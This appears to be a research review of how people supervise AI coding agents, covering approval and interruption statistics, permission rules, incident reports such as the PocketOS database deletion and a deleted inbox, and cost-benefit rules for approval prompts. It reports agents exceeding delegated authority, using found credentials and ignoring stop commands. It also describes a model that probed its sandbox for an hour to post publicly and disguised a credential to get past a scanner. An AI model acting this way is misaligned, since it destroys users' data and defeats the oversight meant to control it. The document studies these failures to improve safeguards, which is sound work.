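Anthropic thinks supervision becomes more selective as users gain experience. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Supervision may instead weaken, because people get tired of prompts, turn them off, and replace only some of the lost checks with interruptions. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, and the records don't show whether they were watching the rest.

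Some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals, which weakens the rise in interruptions as evidence of active monitoring. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but someone without prompts has to interrupt it.

Longer turns also give people more to interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, each request from a novice led to about five actions and each request from an expert to about 12. The study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience with Claude Code. But if turns lengthen by a similar amount as users gain experience, interruptions would fall from about 1 to about 0.75 per 100 actions.

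Most interruptions may have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The heaviest users may also have preferred fewer prompts from the start. The comparison covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day.

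To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know how often the agent did something harmful and how often the user stopped it in time. If supervision becomes more selective with experience, experienced users should stop at least as large a share of harmful actions as new users do, but if it weakens, they should stop a smaller share even though they interrupt more often. Researchers would have to check a random sample of sessions, including those that nobody interrupted, because those would contain the missed problems. They would also need to follow the same people over time.

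The public records of real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026) could help. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, interrupted when the agent began installing software instead, and repeated the request word for word. But *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that SWE-chat covers only developers who installed a logging tool and saved its records with their code. This limits the data to a few hundred projects and favours sessions that went well, so the data may leave out many of the failures that matter most here.

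### Watching several agents at once

Selective supervision works only if the user notices when the agent goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this approach fallible for that reason, and warns that it will work less well as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents together.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The tasks are also getting bigger. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

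In Jellyfish Research's data, users were active for 30% of the time or less in 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest ones. The difference is partly due to measuring activity as a share of the turn, since two minutes of typing takes up most of a three-minute turn but very little of a two-hour one. Users could also be watching without typing, though few people are likely to watch a screen closely for two hours.

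People could instead check the agent's actions afterwards, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers log or audit them. It also suggests, as a hypothesis for later research, that developers who watch an agent and interrupt when necessary read its approval requests less closely. If so, watching partly replaces careful approval.

### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

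People approved 97% of permission prompts, up from roughly 93% in Anthropic's earlier figures. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may well be true, since testers in its experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. But most prompts are harmless, so careful people would also approve nearly all of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more closely than individual commands, since a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, usually before any work has started. They may also find more to disagree with, because they care more about the choices in a plan than about the exact command that carries one out. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

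A plan also contains many choices, and users may reject it because they disagree with just one. Suppose users object to 3% of choices, the same rate at which they refuse prompts. If a plan has 16 independent choices, the chance that they object to at least one is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. The difference between prompts and plans could therefore arise even if people read both equally carefully.

An experiment could test whether people read plans more closely than permission prompts by showing some people a mistake in a plan and others the same mistake in a permission prompt. For example, the user might ask to delete only local branches, and the plan or prompt would include deleting branches on the server too. If more people caught the mistake in the plan, that would be much better evidence of closer reading.

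### Rules that allow almost anything

Many users also have standing rules that let the agent skip permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed every command that starts an interpreter, such as Python.

A rule that lets an agent run Python without asking allows nearly everything in practice, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. A user might add the rule so that the agent can run tests, but the agent could then also use Python to delete files or send data elsewhere.

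Anthropic's 5% and 43% could be shares of all these users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly half of active terminal users had rules this broad in the first case, and about a quarter in the second.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let every command beginning with "python" run without approval. The researchers attribute this to users' frustration at having to approve mundane actions, such as simple scripts and network requests.

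According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had either used that mode at some point or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command.

The risk of turning off approval checks depends on where the agent was running, which the 25% figure doesn't account for. Turning them off could be sensible in the ready-made container Anthropic provides for running agents unattended, but very dangerous on a laptop with passwords for a company's live database.

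Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says its agents stop 40% less often in a sandbox than without one. Fewer prompts may give users less reason to write broad rules, though neither figure measures this.

Default settings make it harder to infer trust from these records. Until August 2026, new Claude Code users had to approve actions unless they changed the settings, so some of the increase in auto-approval may have come from users finding a setting they would have wanted from the start. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that with auto mode as the default, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than before. A long run may now show only that the user kept the default settings.

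### Limits built into companies' agents

Companies that build agents for their staff or customers often decide in advance how much freedom the agents will have. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in full or trial use, across industries such as banking and technology. Of the 60 builders who answered a question about how long their agent ran before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten steps, and 47% said fewer than five.

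The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them used a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent that prepared insurance approvals always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. It had some freedom within each task but couldn't change the sequence. Another agent could investigate faults in live systems and write reports, but only engineers could make changes. Teams said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, agents' plans varied, and long runs took too much time.

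The ten-step limit is less restrictive than it may sound. In Anthropic's study, each request to Claude Code led to about ten actions on average, although some led to more than 100. A "step" in the survey may not equal one action, but these agents may differ from Claude Code mainly in their longest runs.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional contacts. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The limits on agents may have loosened since the data was collected.

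Anthropic studied a different sample, nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude judged that 73% of the calls had some human involvement, which is probably too high because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The share was 67% for complex work and 87% for the simplest tasks. Claude also judged that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. At that rate, agents would take about 8,000 irreversible actions in every million calls.

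### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Permission settings matter mainly because they prevent harm. Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The comparison included only accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data.

A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 meant a reversible change to the user's own files, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions also had a higher rate at every other level of severity that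 Anthropic tested.

This fits with auto mode preventing harm but doesn't prove it, because users chose their own mode. Some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more work that could damage a live database, and so more serious harm, even if manual approval prevents harm just as well as auto mode.

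The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the system flagged 190 in manual mode and 500 in auto mode, including all 12 seriously harmful sessions in each. The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

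The results are also uncertain because a model did the grading. If the grader resembles the model that reviews actions in auto mode, it may overlook the same harmful actions the reviewer missed, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The grader also had to judge what the user had asked for, which auto mode's reviewer often got wrong in Anthropic's earlier tests.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by assigning sessions to the two modes at random, then having people grade a random sample from each without knowing which mode each session used. Serious harm is rare, so the sample would have to be very large. Researchers could also ask the people whose systems the agent changed, since they may know about damage that doesn't appear in the session.

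## Incident reports: what went wrong and which limits were missing

People sometimes publish accounts of how an agent damaged their systems, and companies occasionally disclose their own failures. Many of these accounts describe the failure step by step, so a reader can work out what the user expected and which limit would have prevented the harm.

### Sorting 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted public incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. They searched 3,754 records in the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After checking 950 candidates against the news reports behind them, they kept 695.

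The researchers sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. An incident could count under more than one kind, so the totals for the 12 kinds add up to 1,142. Two of the researchers separately coded the same 139 incidents, agreed closely, and then divided up the rest.

In the largest category, with 261 incidents, agents reached further or did more than the user had knowingly delegated. In 60 incidents, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 42, someone tried to stop the agent or take over from it but failed.

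The researchers use "agent" broadly, so their collection includes incidents involving chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the incidents, a person took part in every step. The system led the work in the other 242, and only those incidents involved systems that resemble agents such as Claude Code. The two groups differ most in whether anyone could intervene.

| Kind of failure | Person involved throughout (453 incidents) | System led the work (242 incidents) |
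|---|---|---|
| Went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Error went unnoticed until it affected something else | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely chance to intervene | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Attempt to intervene failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could effectively repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| A permission granted for one purpose spread to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |

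Going beyond the task was equally common in both groups. People lacked a chance to intervene mostly when systems worked alone. This is partly true by definition, because a person who takes part in every step can usually object. Wang and colleagues warn against using these counts to measure how common each failure is. The incidents in the second group are also mostly more recent, so newer products or journalists' changing interests could explain some of the differences.

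Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. This is plausible, but incident reports can't test it because each describes one model in one setup. The overreach tests that ran the same models in four products are better evidence for it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

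The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk on Railway. For that it needed an API token, a key that lets software give commands to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

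The agent sent one deletion command with this token, and Railway's system carried it out in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The command deleted the volume that held the live database. It also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

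Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the command but disputes two other points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available, though he concedes that Railway's design didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster.

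Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 announcement and describes the recovery as apparently complete. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* says the recovery came within an hour of the Railway chief executive's involvement, whereas Crane was still waiting for an answer after more than 30 hours. Both can be right if the chief executive stepped in after that wait. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, still lists "significant data loss".

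### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this answer as a confession. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* also finds it revealing, because the agent "articulated that it guessed".

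The model wrote its answer after the deletion, when asked what went wrong, and presumably with the command and its result in the context. A language model can write a convincing explanation from that material whether or not the explanation matches what produced the command. The agent may well have "guessed", but its answer is poor evidence of that. The log of its tool calls and anything it wrote before the deletion would be better evidence.

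One part of the answer can be checked. It quotes a rule against destructive git commands that the user hasn't requested, and Crane confirms that this is consistent with Cursor's standard instructions. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so even software that enforced this rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion.

### What would have saved the database

Crane expected the agent to keep to its task and stay in the test copy. He was wrong about that, and also about what the token could do and what would disappear with the volume, so he had little chance of foreseeing the consequences. A permission prompt might not have helped him, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show that it held live data.

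The project tokens Abdelwahab describes can be limited to a single environment, and one limited to staging couldn't have deleted the live volume. But Crane wanted the token for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, he would have needed a token for the live environment, which might still have been able to delete its storage. Crane argues that tokens should also be limited by type of operation, which would have prevented this.

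A delay before deletion would have worked regardless of the token's permissions. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately. A customer had run into this difference less than two weeks before the PocketOS case. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, the customer asked to recover a volume deleted on April 13, and an employee replied that the 48-hour window didn't cover that kind of deletion. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to all deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

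The agent's search for a token also resembles Anthropic's case of an agent that looked for other credentials after a login error. The two cases involved different companies and harnesses but the same first step, which suggests that users should expect an agent to try any credential it can find. It is therefore safer to keep powerful credentials out of an agent's reach than to rely on it not to look for them.

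### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same routine had worked well on a small "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

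Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash every email older than February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. From her phone, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was on to end the process.

Compaction is a credible explanation for how the deletions began, because agents in the laboratory test based on this case deleted emails only after compaction. But it is still Yue's own diagnosis, and she wasn't sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something and hadn't yet figured that part out.

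Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new ones. OpenClaw may have held her messages until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Her posts don't show which happened. Ending the process would have stopped the agent in either case, but she couldn't do that from her phone.

Afterwards the agent admitted breaking her instruction. It told her that it had saved a rule to its memory and that "it won't happen again". The agent could have admitted this even if the original instruction had been lost in compaction, since her complaints would have been enough to tell it what it had done wrong. The saved rule will help only if the harness puts it back into the context each time.

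Accounts differ even on the basic outcome. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that it "irreversibly deleted" more than 200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single news report, says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. "Irreversibly" may be too strong, because the command in the screenshot refers to trashing emails, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

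Yue predicted that the agent would follow her instruction because it had done so for weeks. She called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. The small inbox never filled the agent's context, so using the agent there could not show whether the instruction would survive compaction.

If the agent had been given read-only access to the inbox, its delete commands would have failed even if it lost her instruction. That access would have been enough for its task, which was only to suggest deletions.

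### A model that wouldn't give up

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that had two conflicting instructions. OpenAI was internally using a new model that it had designed to work alone for very long periods. It gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement.

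OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the challenge's own instructions, which ask participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted the result publicly.

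OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The harm was small, but if the post had contained customer data, withdrawing it would not have made the data private again.

In another run, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked one attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past it. The model explained what it was doing in its comments to the user, so somebody reading them at the time could have stopped it, but few people read along with a run that lasts for days.

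After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model. It concluded that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result the user would never approve. It built a monitor that reviews everything the agent has done so far, looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit, and can pause the run and alert the user. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better.

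To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on that machine. The command did nothing only because it timed out, so rating it low in severity seems generous.

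The replays also came from failures OpenAI already knew about, so they provide little evidence about new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, argues that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI says no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so it starts with limited access and pauses when something goes wrong. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

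OpenAI's staff had presumably expected the model to follow their instruction over the challenge's, and expected the sandbox to contain it if it didn't. Posting to GitHub requires a login, so keeping every GitHub credential away from the model would have been a second barrier. The new monitor might also have caught the escape attempts, since they went on for an hour. Other agents under test in 2026 also reached outside systems from environments that their testers thought were closed, which is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone.

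### Shorter cases

Wang and colleagues describe several other incidents in enough detail to suggest a missing limit.

| Agent | What it did | Limit that would probably have held |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | Deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on all changes | No write access to the live database during the freeze |
| Amazon's Kiro | Deleted and rebuilt a live environment while fixing a bug | An account of its own, without the engineer's powers |
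| Google's Antigravity | Wiped a whole drive partition while clearing one project's cache | A sandbox that allows changes only in the project folder |
| OpenAI's Operator | Bought eggs for about $31 when a journalist asked it to find cheap ones | No access to the stored payment card |
| An agent exploring a gym's booking system | Removed another member from a waiting list | A booking system that lets members change only their own bookings |

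In the Replit case, the user asked the agent 11 times not to change anything, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese trade report. Repeating an instruction doesn't change an agent's permissions.

Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems. Kiro was working with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that requirement, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Anyone who lets an agent use their account should check which approvals that account can skip.

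The gym case is unusual because the person harmed, another member, had no connection with the agent or its user. The agent reported that it couldn't restore that member's place. A check in the booking system would have protected the member more reliably than any setting on the user's side.

### Why the reports don't give a rate

Public collections of incident reports can't be used to calculate how often agents cause harm, because they include only some of the harmful incidents and don't record how many tasks agents attempted.

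Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had skipped and found 23 that belonged in the study. From that rate, they estimated that the search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents in the two collections. The collections themselves are also incomplete. One has 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six appear in both.

Many failures never reach a public collection. Crane, Yue and the law professor William Baude told their stories publicly and drew press coverage. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of Baude's notes and his current syllabus after he asked it to update page numbers in some old lecture notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox. Most people who get their files back would have no reason to tell a journalist. Wang and colleagues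 also excluded 52 candidates because no failure or harm had occurred. Near misses are more likely to appear in a company's internal log, such as Anthropic's, and outsiders see only the examples the company chooses to publish.

The total also depends on what the person counting includes. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, counts 188 cases of harm without an attacker. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the research, Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. Cyera recorded real damage in 137 cases, including 65 caused by deleted data. Somebody could quote any of these figures as the number of incidents.

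Even a complete count of incidents can mislead if the number of tasks is unknown. If one product causes 20 damaging deletions in a million jobs and another causes 5 in 10,000, the first will have four times as many reports against it, although the second causes deletions at 25 times the rate. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor as evidence of a pattern. They show that his case wasn't unique, but not that Cursor is worse than its competitors.

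Incident reports also over-represent failures in which a limit was missing, because there is usually nothing to report when a narrow token or a sandbox stops a deletion. The reports therefore can't show what share of dangerous actions existing limits stop, or how much useful work a proposed limit would block. RIAMO reports Cyera's estimate that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. That estimate assumes people would have refused the dangerous actions, but testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than one in seven.

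Some reports don't establish that an agent was responsible. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a television series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its release. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the broadcaster TV4 blamed human factors and a failed backup system, but didn't entirely rule out AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says that TV4's investigation attributed the deletion to "the human factor" and not AI. Both human error and an agent might have been involved, since giving an agent write access to the only copy of a finished season would also be a human error.

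Better records would settle some of these questions. Wang and colleagues point out that neither collection records how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. For the Swedish series, a log of the commands run on the server could show whether an agent or a person issued the deletion.

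## From prediction to permission: a decision rule and the competing recommendations

A user who can't be sure what an agent will do still has to decide which of its actions should wait for approval. One way is to compare the burden of a permission prompt with the harm it is likely to prevent.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is unwanted, *L* the loss if it runs, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of asking. A prompt prevents harm only when the action is unwanted and the reviewer notices, so asking pays when

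*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to delete branches on a shared server. There is a 0.5% chance that the user doesn't want this, a mistake would cost $10,000, and asking costs $0.50, which is about 30 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. These values are illustrative. Asking saves $6.80 on average if the reviewer catches 13.6% of unwanted actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and $2.50 if the reviewer catches 5%. Both savings are greater than the $0.50 cost, so asking is worthwhile in either case.

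Now suppose the company starts keeping deleted branches for a month, so that a mistake costs only $100 of somebody's time. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the prompt saves about $0.07, less than the $0.50 it costs. Even with a reviewer who caught every mistake, it would only break even.

A prompt can be worth its cost and still leave most of the risk. In the original example, the expected loss is $50 without a prompt and $43.20 with one. Keeping the deleted branches cuts the expected loss to $0.50.

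The number of prompts can also affect how well people review each one. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose habit explains the whole fall, and an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.5% chance of being unwanted. If unwanted, 20 of the actions would cost $10,000 each and the other 980 would cost $100 each. At $0.50 per prompt, asking about all 1,000 costs $500 and, at 5% detection, prevents about $75 in expected losses. Asking about only the 20 costs $10 and, at 17% detection, prevents $170.

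With fewer prompts, a person can spend longer on each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took 17 seconds longer with the most informative screen than with the plainest one, which costs about $0.28 of a person's time. For the server deletion, that extra time is worth its cost if it raises detection by at least 0.6 percentage points.

The result changes again when a person reviews commands after an automated reviewer. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. At that rate, adding a person after automated review of the server deletion would save about $0.28, less than the prompt costs. The prompt would be worth its cost only if the potential loss were about $17,500 or more.

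The rule leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who refuses an acceptable action wastes some of the agent's work, so a full calculation would add that loss to *c*.

### Errors in the estimates

Both *p* and *L* are predictions, but a rough guess is often enough. In the server example, asking would still be worthwhile at a 13.6% detection rate even if the user had overestimated *p* by a factor of 13.

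Mistakes about *L* can be much larger. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, thought his token could only manage web domains, so he would have expected a small loss and had little reason to require a prompt. Users may also leave out losses to other people, such as the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list.

An average is also a poor guide to ruinous losses. The rule treats a 0.01% chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $1,000, but a small company might not survive losing $10 million.

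### Classes of reversibility

Since *L* is hard to estimate, some researchers start with the easier question of whether anyone can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
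| R2, compensable | A known further step with a limited cost and an acceptable result | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user can already restore that state, and nobody outside their control has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a branch on a shared server might meet the first two conditions, but it arguably doesn't meet the third if a colleague's nightly build fails before anyone restores the branch.

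The same tool can do both harmless and harmful things, so the classifier also checks the arguments of each call. It assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise. A company can move some actions into R1 by saving a copy before the agent acts, if the harness confirms that the copy exists. Saving a copy can't make a disclosure reversible, because the recipients will still know what they read.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether an agent's changes can be undone. When someone edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's edits in every test. A method that merged the versions kept the later edits if they were in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line. In Git, the documented way to undo the agent's commit removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and kept the agent's. A working undo command therefore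 doesn't guarantee a small loss, especially where several people share the same files.

People can also disagree about which class an action belongs to. The researchers drafted classes for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some disagreements were about whether to count side effects such as notifications. The review suggests that the classes need tighter definitions before different companies could apply them the same way, although it was not an independent test of accuracy.

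The scheme didn't reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs to count how often it would have asked for approval. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asked before every change. In runs where an attacker had misled the agent, the scheme covered all 29 harmful actions, while the simple rule covered 18. The scheme covered the other 11 because it treated web requests as a way for data to leak.

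Reversibility is only part of *L*. An email about lunch can't be undone but does no harm, and an outage can be very expensive even when it is fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present the classes as a supplement to judging severity.

### A system that weighs probability and consequence

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, combine severity, reversibility and the chance of failure. CASEL is software that sits between an agent and its tools and chooses how to handle each tool call. It can run the call, verify it first, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify the request, ask for approval, or decline to act. For each available response it calculates

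*γ* × *p* × *L* + *k*

where *L* runs from 0 to 1, *γ* is the share of failures that would get past the response, and *k* is the cost in computing and human attention. It then chooses the response with the lowest total. If the only choices were to run the action or to ask a person, this would be the same as the rule above, because *γ* is 1 − *d*.

For a money transfer with a 20% chance of being wrong and a consequence of 0.9, one setting of the paper's cost weights gives scores of 0.18 for running it, about 0.10 for verifying it and about 0.06 for asking for approval. CASEL picks the option with the lowest score, so it asks for approval. A web search with the same chance of being wrong but a consequence of 0.05 scores 0.01 without a check and at least 0.02 with any check, so CASEL runs it without one.

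Reversibility determines which responses are available. CASEL can try a reversible change in a sandbox, for example, but not a final payment.

Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which actions to check in a simulation with 6,000 test runs of 20 actions each, and they repeated the simulation 20 times. Every method except the one with no checks used the same amount of computation.

| What determined the checks | Runs with a seriously harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
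|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Chance of failure | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Chance of failure × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |

Choosing which actions to check by their likelihood of failure alone helped much less than also considering their consequences. Compared with simply multiplying the likelihood of failure by the severity of the consequences, CASEL sent about 30% fewer actions to a person but allowed slightly more serious errors.

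The researchers also tested verification alone, without the sandbox or approval, and the rate of serious harm rose to 15.5%. They attribute the difference to matching each check to the action's reversibility. But the sandbox and approval were also the two most effective checks, so the test doesn't isolate the value of knowing which actions are reversible.

Limiting the total risk in each run made things worse, with serious harm in 11.8% of runs. Once a run had reached that limit, the software used its checks on low-risk actions near the end. In a version where 10% of actions rested on an unclear request, asking users what they meant cut the rate of serious harm from 19.1% to 8.4%.

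The main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works. In the simulation, human approval stops 96% of failures. If it stopped only 13.6%, asking a human to approve the money transfer would score about 0.21, which is worse than running it with no check, and CASEL would choose verification instead. They did test halving the effectiveness of every check, which raised serious harm from 7.0% to 21.0%, but human approval would then still catch 48% of failures, a far higher rate than Anthropic's testers achieved.

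In further tests, serious harm rose to 16.6% when the software's estimates of *p* were half the correct size, and to 18.8% when its estimates of the consequences were too low by the same factor. Methods like this therefore depend heavily on the accuracy of the predictions they start from.

Developers, governments and researchers disagree about which part of the calculation to improve. Some want to raise *d* with better reviewers, and some want to reduce *L* with tighter limits. Others want to lower *p* through training, or to use an agent's record to show that *p* is already low.

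### A person approves consequential steps

In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required", so that people remain meaningfully accountable for what agents do. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 14 will require that people can oversee and stop those systems.

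OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to share an understanding of when the agent must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent lists its proposed flights and hotel, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether they are right.

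The best argument for human approval is that only the user can settle what a vague request left open, such as whether "old branches" includes those on the server. Approval also makes clear who is responsible for the decision.

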